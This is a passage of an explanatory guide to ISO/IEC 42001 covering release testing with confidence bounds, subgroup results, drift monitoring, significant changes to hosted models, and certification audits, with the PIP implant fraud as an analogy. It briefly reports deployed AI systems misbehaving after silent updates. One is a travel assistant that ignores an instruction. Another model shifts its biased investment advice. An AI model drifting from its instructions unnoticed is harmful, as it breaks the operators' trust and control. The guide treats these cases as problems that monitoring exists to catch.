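The words "with 95% confidence" greatly affect how much testing the company must do. Software that misses exactly 2% of strokes has a 98% chance of detecting any one stroke. If the cases are independent, its chance of detecting n strokes in a row is 0.98ⁿ.

The company wants to avoid releasing software with a miss rate of 2% or more because of a lucky test. It decides that such software should have at most a 5% chance of passing. If passing means no misses at all, the test needs enough cases to satisfy this condition:

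0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.98 = 148.3

The company therefore needs at least 149 stroke cases, and the software must detect all of them. With 148, the chance of a lucky pass would be slightly above 5%.

In the first test, the software misses three of 149 strokes, or 2.0%. Software with a true miss rate of 5.1% would have a 5% chance of missing three or fewer, so 5.1% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. The company does not release the software, because the result is consistent with missing one stroke in 20 as well as with the company's limit of one in 50.

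If the test requires a perfect score, good software will often fail. Software that misses only 1% of strokes, half the limit, has a 22% chance of detecting 149 in a row. A larger test can allow some misses without making bad software more likely to pass by luck.

| Misses allowed | Strokes needed for a 2% limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |
| 3 | 386 |

With 386 cases and three misses allowed, the software with a 1% miss rate has a 46% chance of passing. The company must choose a row before seeing any results. If it starts with 149 cases, finds one miss and then extends the test to 236, bad software gets a second chance to pass, and the 5% limit no longer holds.

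The calculation also requires independent, real cases. Two calls about the same patient are not independent. The company should identify strokes from hospital diagnoses and trace them back to the calls. If it used only calls in which the handler suspected a stroke, it would leave out the cases that people find hardest to recognise, where the software could help most.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require any of this arithmetic or mention a confidence level. B.6.2.6 partly supports the approach by recommending that an organisation consider its criteria, metrics and values when deciding how much data to use. If the company had written only "a miss rate of 2% or less", its staff might have rounded three misses in 149 down to 2% and recorded a pass.

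### Four groups of callers and a noise range

Software can have a low overall miss rate and still work badly for one group. The company expects difficulties with slurred speech and unfamiliar accents, so it divides callers into four groups: patients calling for themselves, care-home staff, other people speaking their first language, and other people speaking a second language. It improves the software and collects 386 new stroke calls for each group, all within the noise range. If one call in 100 is about a stroke, the company must search the records of at least 154,400 calls.

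| Callers | Strokes | Missed | Miss rate | Upper bound (95%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients themselves | 386 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% | Pass |
| Care-home staff | 386 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.2% | Pass |
| Others, first language | 386 | 0 | 0% | 0.8% | Pass |
| Others, second language | 386 | 11 | 2.8% | 4.7% | Fail |
| All callers | 1,544 | 14 | 0.9% | 1.4% | |

If the company had set only a single target for all callers together, the software would have passed comfortably. The overall rate also depends on the mix of callers. In a city where half the strokes came from people speaking a second language, the same software would miss about 1.6% overall instead of 0.9%.

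Requiring a pass in every group makes the test harder for good software as well. Software that misses 0.5% of strokes in each group would have only a 5% chance of passing four tests of 149 cases with no misses allowed, but a 57% chance of passing four tests of 386 cases with up to three misses allowed in each. Organisations that want separate results for several groups therefore need to plan for much more data, or they will reject software that meets their needs.

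The company then checks the noise range. Most calls within it have fairly little background noise, so the results are weak evidence about calls near the 10-decibel limit. The company adds traffic noise to the 386 recordings of people speaking their first language until the voice is only 10 decibels louder than the background. The software now misses three strokes, which just meets the target. At 5 decibels it misses 40, or about 10%, which is no better than a handler with a list of questions. The company therefore has good reason to keep the limit at 10 decibels.

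These noisy recordings come from the same 386 patients, so they show the effect of noise but do not count as new cases. The company should also add noise to the calls in a second language, since that combination is probably the hardest for the software.

The company has met the other criteria, so one group of callers is the only remaining obstacle to release. The software flags 4% of calls that are not about strokes, and the call handlers do well in the simulations.

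### When a system misses its target

B.6.2.4 recommends that an organisation in this position "reconsider or manage the deficiencies" of the system's intended use, its performance requirements and how the organisation deals with the effects on people. This leaves the company with several options:

- It can delay the release, collect more recordings of people speaking a second language and retrain the model.
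- It can narrow the intended use to the three groups that passed.
- It can raise the limit for the fourth group, for example to 5%.
- It can release the software for everyone and have handlers ask the standard questions in every call from the fourth group, whatever the software shows.

None of these is forbidden. The company would breach A.6.2.5 if it deployed the software before meeting one of its own deployment conditions, but it can first change the condition through its approval process.

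An organisation can also keep a target out of its release criteria. The company could make the 2% limit an evaluation criterion, which staff test and report on, while its release criteria require only that testing is complete. If the system then missed the target, only the recommendation in B.6.2.4 would apply.

Clause 8.3 is firmer and says that an organisation must review and revalidate any measure in its risk treatment plan that proves ineffective, then update the plan. Under clause 6.1.3, designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. If the company's plan includes the software as a measure against missed strokes, the failed test triggers these duties. The company can still release the software, but managers have to take responsibility for the release.

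The company narrows the intended use to exclude callers who are speaking a second language. For these calls, handlers will press a key that switches the software off and brings up the standard questions. The company repeats the user testing because the plan fails if handlers forget the key. It changes the intended use in its documentation, and the medical director and the head of operations sign. One control room starts using the software while the developers collect more recordings.

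Refusing to release a system can also harm people. Handlers with a list of questions miss 10% of strokes, while the software misses 2.8% even in its worst group. If every missed target had to stop a release, patients would be left with the less accurate method. The fair comparison is between handlers with and without the software, since handlers may ask fewer questions once they trust the alerts. By the same reasoning, excluding people speaking a second language may be wrong for them, and the company should compare the two methods for that group before treating the exclusion as permanent.

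Targets are also partly guesses, because an organisation sets them before it knows what is achievable. B.6.2.2 recommends revisiting requirements when new information arises. A strict rule might lead to worse targets. If a team knew that missing a 2% target would stop its project, it would have good reason to propose 5% instead.

The case against letting an organisation relax a target is that it makes the decision when it has the most to gain from relaxing it. By then it has spent the money, promised a date and perhaps signed a contract. Almost any failure can look acceptable in those conditions, and the people who bear the risk take no part in the decision.

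Repeated testing makes the problem worse. Software with a true miss rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires no misses in 149 cases. If the company changed nothing and repeated the test on fresh cases until the software passed, it would have about a 40% chance of a pass within ten attempts. Someone who saw only the last report would find nothing wrong with it.

Customers may not learn that a target has changed. An organisation that includes control A.8.2 must give users the necessary information, but it decides what is necessary. Staff in a control room could read that the software "meets its 5% target" without learning that the organisation changed the target from 2% a week before the release.

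On balance, flexibility is the better policy for a standard with such a wide range of uses, but the objections are serious enough that organisations should limit their discretion in advance. The stroke company could state in its release criteria who may relax a target and on what grounds, require new test data after every failure, and keep the results of all attempts. ISO/IEC 42001 allows such rules but does not require them.

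## Reassessment at intervals and after changes

A system that met its release criteria may later fail them because someone has changed it or it now handles different cases. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes four kinds of check that an organisation repeats.

| Check | What the organisation examines | When | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk assessment (8.2) | Risks to itself, individuals and societies | At planned intervals, or when someone proposes a significant change or one occurs | shall |
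| AI system impact assessment (8.4) | Effects on people and societies | At planned intervals, or when someone proposes a significant change | shall |
| Evaluation of the AI system (B.6.2.4) | The system's performance against documented criteria | As often as the organisation decides | should |
| Review of the management system (9.1 to 9.3) | Whether its own processes work | Monitoring when the organisation decides; internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals | shall |

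No clause sets an interval, so the X-ray company could plan a risk assessment every month or every five years. An auditor who thought five years was too long could ask for the company's reasons but could not cite a maximum. Certification bodies' yearly visits probably discourage very long intervals.

How often an organization evaluates an AI system can depend on the system's impact assessment. The retail chain might test its applicant-ranking tool every month, because errors can keep people from getting jobs, but test a tool that sorts photographs of furniture once a year.

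One kind of check cannot replace another. In a management review, top management must consider trends in monitoring results, audit results and nonconformities, and changes in the organisation's circumstances (clause 9.3.2). If the X-ray company's managers hold this review only every January, a detection rate that began falling in June may go unnoticed for six months while hospitals use the weaker software.

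Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 also differ in which changes trigger reassessment. An organisation must repeat its risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but its impact assessment only when they "are proposed to occur". On a literal reading, a change that nobody proposed triggers only the risk assessment. Clause 8.1 partly fills this gap by requiring the organisation to review the consequences of unintended changes and act against any harm as necessary.

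### Control A.6.2.6: operation and monitoring

An organisation that includes control A.6.2.6 shall define and document what a system needs for its ongoing operation. The control then lists a minimum, but introduces it with "should", so even the minimum is only a recommendation. It has four parts, which B.6.2.6 explains:

- **Monitoring** can cover errors and failures, and whether the system performs as expected on production data, meaning the real cases it receives in use.
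- **Repairs** should follow a set process for responding to failures and fixing them.
- **Updates** should also follow a process, which covers the affected components, the schedule and what the organisation tells users.
- **Support** should take account of how users get help and how they report problems.

On a literal reading, a company could include the control but leave out performance monitoring. But clause 9.1 requires the company to determine what needs monitoring, and an auditor could ask why it excluded the performance of its main product.

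Some systems keep learning from new cases after release. B.6.2.6 recommends monitoring whether such a system still meets its design goals. The original release test provides little evidence of this because the system has since changed. Suppose the X-ray software learned from every radiologist's final report. If tired radiologists overlooked some of the same fractures as the software, it would learn to treat those fractures as healthy bone and would miss more of them. The company could instead collect the reports, retrain a separate copy every three months, and put that copy through the release tests before any hospital uses it.

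The organisation may also need to undo a change. B.6.2.7 suggests documenting a plan for managing failures, which can include returning to an earlier version or switching off some features.

Monitoring is far from universal, even in medicine. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which only 58.1% monitored their AI after implementation in 2024. Most of the hospitals that did monitor had no continuous way of detecting drift.

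### Data drift and concept drift

A system's performance can fall even if nobody changes the model. Data drift is a change in the cases a system receives, and concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same case. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, reports that a model's predictions can fail in hospitals after a change in how common a disease is, a new treatment guideline or a switch to different laboratory hardware.

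Suppose the X-ray software detects 95% of displaced fractures, in which the bone has shifted, but only 70% of hairline fractures. At release, one in five fractures is hairline. A year later, a hospital opens a fast-track clinic where doctors treat obviously broken wrists without the software. Most of the fractures it is still used on are hairline.

| | Fractures at release | Detected | Fractures a year later | Detected |
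|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | 800 | 760 (95%) | 400 | 380 (95%) |
| Hairline | 200 | 140 (70%) | 600 | 420 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |

The software still detects each type of fracture as well as before, but its overall detection rate has fallen below the company's release target of 85%. If h is the share of hairline fractures, the detection rate is 95% − 25% × h, which reaches 85% when h is 40%. The company could therefore treat the share of hairline fractures as an operational factor and set its upper limit at 40%.

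Concept drift could lower the detection rate. Suppose the hospital adopts a guideline under which some faint lines, previously recorded as bruised bone, now count as fractures. This adds 100 fractures to the 1,000, and the software detects 14 of them. Its detection rate falls from 80% (800 of 1,000) to 74% (814 of 1,100), although the images look the same as before.

If the company reran its original release test, the software would still score 90%, because neither the model nor the test images have changed. A fixed test set is useful for detecting changes in the model, but the company needs recent cases to detect drift. To correct the data drift, it could train the model on more hairline fractures. To correct the concept drift, it would have to relabel its old images before retraining, or the model would learn the old definition again.

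### A monthly alarm

Radiologists at the hospital check every image, so the company can find out which fractures the software missed. Suppose they confirm 50 fractures a month. The software would miss about five of them at a detection rate of 90%, and about ten at 80%. The company wants an alarm when monthly misses reach a limit.

Chance makes the choice of limit difficult, because even an unchanged system has good and bad months. If each fracture is an independent case, the binomial distribution gives these results:

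| Misses in a month that trigger the alarm | Average time between false alarms (rate still 90%) | Average time to detect a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 8 months | 1.2 months |
| 10 or more | 3.4 years | 1.8 months |
| 12 or more | 26 years | 3.5 months |

With a limit of eight, the company investigates a false alarm every eight months, and staff may stop taking the alarm seriously. With a limit of 12, false alarms almost disappear, but the software misses about 17 extra fractures before a real alarm, compared with about six when the limit is eight. The right choice depends on what an investigation costs and what a missed fracture does to a patient. A radiologist who reads every image will catch many of the misses, so a limit of ten seems reasonable here. If nobody checked the images, the company would have good reason to choose eight.

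The company can improve on this trade-off by combining evidence from several months. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of monitoring clinical AI, mentions cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts as one method. In a simple version, the company subtracts seven from each month's misses and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It investigates when the total reaches six. Three months with nine, nine and ten misses, all below the monthly limit of 12, would bring the total to two, four and then seven, which triggers an investigation.

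Each of these rules depends on someone finding the misses. For software that reports X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images the software has passed as normal. Finding misses this way can require reading many images. In the earlier example of a clinic with 1,000 patients, the software passed 860 wrists as healthy, and five of them were fractured. A random sample of 100 of those 860 would contain, on average, fewer than one missed fracture.

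### What counts as a significant change

Clause 3 does not define "significant change". The closest help is the B.5.2 list of reasons for an impact assessment, which mentions significant changes to a system's purpose, complexity, automation or data but does not explain "significant" either. The organisation therefore has to write its own definition. (EU law has a separate term, "substantial modification", with legal consequences of its own.)

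As a rule of thumb, a change calls for reassessment if it undermines anything the last approval relied on, such as a test result, a risk rating or an assumption about users. Five cases illustrate this.

The X-ray company retrains its model on more images from the same hospitals. The purpose, automation and type of data stay the same, so nothing in the B.5.2 list clearly applies. But the old test results describe the old version, so the company should repeat its release tests. It can reasonably keep its existing risk assessment unless the results differ. If the new model also used patients' medical histories, the data would be more sensitive, and the company would need to review both its risk and impact assessments.

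**A new system prompt.** A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's message. The energy supplier changes one line in its chatbot's prompt, from "offer a transfer to a person if the customer is upset" to "try to solve the problem first". Unlike a new greeting, this edit is significant, because it can keep someone with a gas leak talking to software. Companies need to control who can make such edits. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok reached users.

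If the energy supplier gives its chatbot a tool to change customers' monthly payments, the model and its benchmark scores stay the same. But a mistake that would previously have produced bad advice could now take £400 from someone's bank account. This is a clear increase in automation, so the supplier should repeat both assessments before switching the tool on.

A new group of users can be a significant change even when the engineers have changed nothing. The supplier buys a smaller company with 40,000 customers on prepayment meters, who lose their power when their credit runs out. A slow or wrong answer can now leave a household without power. The engineers' change log is empty, so the supplier will catch the change only if the managers who arrange the purchase know they have to report it.

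When the supplier of a hosted model updates it without notice, the buyer does not know there is anything to assess. If the update turns out to be significant, clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment because the change has occurred. On the literal reading above, clause 8.4 does not require a new impact assessment before the next planned one. The energy supplier would be unwise to rely on that, since the update affects its customers whether or not the clause requires an assessment.

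In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) argue that terms such as "material change" in AI governance lack clear thresholds. They propose requiring a full re-evaluation after a large enough shift in capabilities or refusals, updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a logged disclosure after a change to a component, such as a system prompt or a tool.

The proposal concerns what model providers should disclose, but an organisation could adapt it for its own definition. The adapted version would have to be stricter about tools. Under the original, the chatbot's access to payments could count as only a component change because the model's benchmark scores have not changed, and a log entry would be a poor response to that risk.

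Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each lower the X-ray software's detection rate by half a percentage point, the rate falls from 90% to 85% without any single update looking significant. The company should compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed, as well as with the version just before it.

### Suppliers and hosted models

An organisation that adopts control A.10.3 must establish a process to ensure that its use of suppliers' products and services fits its own approach to responsible AI. Under the guidance in B.10.3, it should consider how much ongoing monitoring each supplier needs and require suppliers to correct components that do not perform as intended.

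Reassessment after changes is difficult when the supplier is a large AI company and the buyer is one of its many customers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the documentation and contracts of five model providers and one hosting company. The stated notice periods for withdrawing generally available models ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. In the two cases where Facchini could compare practice with policy, the provider gave three months' notice instead of six.

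Facchini also measured how much the models changed. In September 2025, Facchini prompted language models from four providers to choose how much to invest in a startup, keeping the pitch the same but varying the founder's name and university. Facchini repeated the test in September and October 2026, adding newer models and a fifth provider, for a total of 248,400 calls. By September 2026, the providers had retired two of the four original models, and a third was no longer available through the same service.

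The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name. With identical prompts, it now gave founders from elite universities an average of €12,966 more than other founders, down from €16,950 a year earlier. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest statistical test. Five weeks later the elite advantage had barely changed, which suggests that the change over the year was not just ordinary variation.

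The 2025 run did not record which version the provider reported serving, so the comparison is somewhat uncertain. Facchini also could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or only how it ran the model. That distinction matters less to a buyer, because the answers its customers receive have changed either way. The preference for elite universities appeared in every run on the original pitch, including those with the successor models, so an old audit would have been correct about the direction of the bias but not its size.

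Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes much more often but in less depth. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models from ten providers and tracked the probabilities each model gave to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the models, or 0.86 per model per year. None of the 19 OpenAI models showed a change.

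Their alarm went off only when a shift was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average and also met a minimum absolute size, so they probably missed smaller changes. They also had no record of true changes to check the alarm against. A shift in probabilities also does not show that a model has become better or worse at anything useful.

Buyers cannot count on suppliers' documents to show that the model being served is the one in the safety evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine providers published enough for an outsider to verify this. Even a dated version name can mislead if the provider redirects it to another model. According to Facchini, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026.

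Under A.10.3, the energy supplier can still request a dated version of the model instead of a general name that always points to the newest one, ask for notice in its contract, and run its own tests every day. It should also have a second model that it has already tested, because it cannot return to the previous version once the provider has retired it. It should check the contract before testing, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

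### Whether planned intervals are too slow

If the energy supplier updates its chatbot every three weeks and repeats its risk assessment once a year, about 17 versions will reach customers between assessments. By the end of the year, the assessment will describe a version that customers no longer use. Facchini argues on similar grounds that organisations should repeat audits when a model changes instead of at fixed intervals.

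Defenders of the standard can reply that the interval is only a fallback, because a significant change triggers a new risk assessment at any time and continuous testing can find changes that nobody announced. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for businesses, describes a travel assistant that had followed an instruction to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update to the model, it occasionally ignored the instruction. It produced no error message, so only a regular check of its answers would have revealed the problem.

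*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing every update on two sets of cases: a permanent set that shows whether old behaviour has changed, and a fresh set that represents new conditions. For the permanent set, it offers a simple measure:

D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the customer to a person. If the energy supplier runs 500 stored messages through both versions and the outcome differs for 30, D is 6%. Staff then read those 30 conversations, because some of the changes may be improvements. D does not measure changes in the content of an answer, so the supplier also has to score the answers.

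Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the supplier needs to know how often the old version's answers change between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when it repeated questions to the same version. A D of 6% might therefore come from this variation alone. Running the old version twice on the 500 messages would give the supplier its own baseline.

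Frequent checks can be inexpensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only a few very short replies. Hourly monitoring would cost an estimated average of $0.52 per hosted model per year. The researchers checked 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public change log. A buyer could use a test like this to decide when to run its full set of 500 messages.

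The reply is convincing for an organisation that tests continuously and defines "significant" sensibly, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not ensure either. The energy supplier could define a significant change as a move to a new generation of model, and then none of its 17 updates would count. Clause 9.1 requires the supplier to decide when to monitor but leaves the frequency to guidance, so a decision to evaluate the chatbot once a quarter would meet that requirement.

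Full assessments make more sense for significant changes than for every update. Teams can run automated tests on every update and have someone spend ten minutes deciding whether the change is significant. If they had to complete a full assessment every three weeks, they would soon start copying the last one.

Reassessment at planned intervals is still necessary because some harms do not follow from any particular change. Recruiters who use a ranking tool for three years may gradually lose the ability to judge an application themselves. No update causes this and no test of the tool would detect it, so the retail chain will probably notice only if it schedules a review that includes asking the recruiters.

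## What auditors check and what certification achieves

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without any outside check. If it seeks certification, auditors from another company examine whether its plans for testing, assessment and review meet the standard, and whether its staff carry them out. The value of the certificate depends largely on what those auditors look at and how easily the organisation could mislead them.

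### From accreditation body to client

A certification body audits organisations and issues certificates. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. UKAS does this in the United Kingdom, COFRAC in France and the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) in India.

Certification bodies work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form dated April 2026, reproduces clauses from both. The certification body lists its procedure for each clause, and NABCB's assessors record whether the clause is met.

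If the X-ray company wants a certificate, it chooses a certification body, signs a contract and pays the fees. The certification body alone decides whether to certify. Staff from the accreditation body can attend the audit to observe the auditors.

ISO does not require certification bodies to be accredited, so a certificate from a company that nobody has checked can look much like one from an accredited body. A buyer can look for the accreditation body's symbol and ask the certification body to confirm the certificate's status and scope, which it must normally do for anyone who asks.

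### The three-year cycle

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certificate normally lasts three years from the decision to certify.

| When | Audit | What the certification body does |
|---|---|---|
| Before certification | Stage 1 | Studies the design of the management system and judges whether the client is ready for stage 2 |
| Before certification | Stage 2 | Evaluates whether the system works in practice and whether the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures |
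| Years 1 and 2 | Surveillance | Reviews internal audits, complaints, changes and earlier failures, among other things |
| Year 3 | Recertification | Evaluates the whole system again before the certificate expires |

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify.

Suppose the X-ray company's release procedure requires a sign-off but does not specify who must give it. An auditor who reads the procedure at stage 1 reports an area of concern, and the company can fix the procedure before stage 2. At stage 2, the auditor asks engineers who approved the latest release, watches someone prepare the next one and reads the files on past releases. Every audit must include interviews, observation and document review, and auditors can add other methods.

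Auditors work from samples. If a company made 12 releases last year and the auditor checks the files for three of them at random, a single release without test results has a 25% chance of being in the sample. If three releases lack results, the auditor has a 62% chance of finding at least one of them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to tell the client at the closing meeting that sampling introduces uncertainty, and to repeat this in the report.

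Auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and describe the evidence for it. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and the certification body must verify that the client has corrected it before granting a certificate. For a minor one, it can accept a plan for correction. One missing test report might be a minor nonconformity, but never keeping any would probably be a major one. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

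Between visits, the client must report anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, the loss of key staff and major changes to processes. A new AI model is not among them, so the X-ray company could replace its model in March and reasonably wait until the next surveillance audit to mention it, as long as its processes stayed the same.

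### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The AI-specific rules are in ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). Its "shall" clauses apply to certification bodies, not their clients.

**Competence.** A certification body must ensure that each auditor:

- has education or training equivalent to university level;
- has worked full-time in information technology or data protection for at least four years, including at least one year related to AI systems;
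- has completed at least 24 hours of training that included AI management system audits;
- has spent at least ten days on audits, or taken part in at least three management-system audits, in the last five years;
- keeps their knowledge of AI and auditing up to date.

One year of AI experience is not much, and someone could gain it by maintaining a shop's recommendation system without learning anything about medical images. ISO/IEC 42006 partly makes up for this by requiring the audit team as a whole to cover the client's technical area, such as image recognition or healthcare, and to know all the controls in Annex A. A technical expert can also advise the team. The expert might notice that the X-ray company's test images came from the same hospital as its training images, but an auditor would have to decide whether that was a nonconformity.

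Audit team leaders need experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed when the rule was published, so ISO/IEC 27001 audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication. Some people leading AI audits today may therefore have trained on information security audits.

**Consulting.** A certification body cannot advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also cannot carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". Otherwise it would later be judging its own work.

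Auditors can still point out opportunities for improvement. They could tell the X-ray company that its records do not show whether the test images were new, but could not recommend a particular product for tracking the images. The certification body's staff can also teach public courses if the content is generic.

ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on calculating how long an audit takes. A certification body can divide the time among its team but cannot reduce the total, and it must add time as needed to evaluate the client's response to each nonconformity. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* lists the size, complexity and maturity of the management system among the factors that determine the time. Auditors must cover everything from staff training to suppliers in that time, so they may spend only a few hours on test records.

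Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold any relevant information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. It then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit will not go ahead until the client grants suitable access.

Auditors therefore have no automatic right to see source code or data, so a client can withhold both and still obtain a certificate. Withholding them is often reasonable. A hospital's contract may forbid the X-ray company from showing patients' images to outsiders, and an auditor can still learn a lot from the data inventory, the labelling instructions and the consent records. An audit without the test results would be much harder to justify.

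The certification body has a financial reason not to insist on access, since it may lose the client to a less demanding competitor. An accreditation body could later question a decision not to insist, but only if it happened to examine that client's file.

### What a certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate records the certification body's conclusion that a client's management system met the standard's requirements within a stated scope. Auditors base this conclusion on a sample of evidence.

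The certificate must identify the client, the standard, the scope and the expiry date. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the version of the statement of applicability, so a customer knows which list of controls to ask for. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services.

The table applies these rules to claims that the X-ray company might make.

| Claim | Does the certificate support it? |
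|---|---|
| "We have a certified AI management system for developing fracture-detection software." | Yes, if that is the scope |
| "Our fracture detector is ISO/IEC 42001 certified." | No. It implies that the certification body certified the product |
| "All our AI work is certified." | Only if the scope covers all of it |
| "Our software detects at least 85% of fractures." | No. This needs test results |
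| "Our AI complies with the law." | No. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 makes clear that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit |

The scopes of real certificates can be easy to misread. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, reported that a South Korean security company's certificate covers the AI used in three named product lines. The certificate gives no information about how often facial recognition opens a door for the wrong person, though a buyer could easily take the named product lines for a list of certified products.

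According to the AIQI Consortium, a new company may be able to obtain a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that suitable policies, procedures and governance are in place. A certificate therefore may not show that the company has released anything, and a customer of a young company has reason to ask whether the auditors have returned since its first release.

Certification bodies treat audit reports as confidential unless the client agrees to disclosure or the law requires it. A company whose auditors found nothing wrong will have a similar certificate to one that corrected four major nonconformities just before the deadline. Customers can ask for the report, and may learn something from a refusal.

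Product certification is separate and falls under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. ISO/IEC notes that a product scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues that ISO certification shows only that an organisation followed procedures, and proposes authorising each AI system for a particular use and place. A system would need to reach a minimum score on each of five measures, including control and auditability. The criticism is fair, but somebody would still have to choose the tests and the minimum scores, the same difficult decision that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each organisation.

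### Whether auditors must test the AI system

Auditors check whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the controls it needs, and whether it has achieved its AI objectives. Neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to run any test on an AI system. If one of the X-ray company's objectives is to detect 85% of fractures, the auditor needs evidence of the detection rate but can take it from the company's own records.

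This check can still be demanding. Suppose an auditor picks version 4.2 of the software and follows it through the files. According to the release log, hospitals received it on 3 June. The test report gives a detection rate of 87%, which is above the company's minimum, but the report is dated 5 June. The auditor can tell from these records, without looking at any X-rays, that the company deployed the software before it knew whether the software met its requirements. This is a serious breach of control A.6.2.5.

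The auditor could also ask to watch an engineer repeat the test. This would reveal an invented figure, but not a test set full of training images, because the software would get the same inflated score again.

There are good reasons not to make auditors do their own testing. The certificate covers a process that may produce dozens of versions over three years, and a test of one version would soon be out of date. An independent test of the fracture detector would also need hundreds of new images with reliable diagnoses, which a certification body is unlikely to have.

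The drawback of this arrangement is that auditors depend on what the client shows them. An audit will probably help an honest client with poor procedures, but a dishonest client with excellent paperwork is harder for auditors to deal with, as a notorious example from medical devices shows.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. EU law required an outside company, known as a notified body, to assess its quality system and the design of its implants. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with a cheaper silicone gel than the one it had declared. According to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP's implants.

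TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected business records or had the implants examined, according to the facts set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (C-219/15). The case began when Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had had her PIP implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

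Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what a notified body had to do. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave this answer:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records.
- It did have a duty to be alert. If it had evidence that a device might not comply with the law, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
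- The purpose of its work was to protect patients, but national law determined whether patients could claim compensation from it.

The ruling left open what counts as evidence. French courts later found such evidence in PIP's purchasing records. In 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants of the relevant type, as many as in the three previous years, but bought none of the approved gel. PIP had deleted records of its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but had not falsified the figures for the approved gel. The auditors had checked the purchasing department in November 2004.

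TÜV Rheinland replied that this comparison was harder than it sounds because PIP bought many raw materials, made several kinds of implant and could have used old stock. It argued that auditors would have had no reason to attempt the calculation unless they already suspected something. This objection has some merit, because almost any fraud looks obvious afterwards. But old stock would hardly explain a year of unusually high production without any purchases.

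France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, agreed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. Its ruling in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) upheld the finding that the mismatch justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. The court overturned other parts of the judgment, including the period for which TÜV Rheinland had to pay compensation, and sent those questions to an appeal court in Lyon.

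A second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), concerned TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary, which had supplied auditors. These auditors had played down the problems they found, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grown steadily closer to the client.

TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that it was itself a victim of a sophisticated fraud, as the French criminal courts had recognised, and that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants.

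### Whether an AI company could do the same

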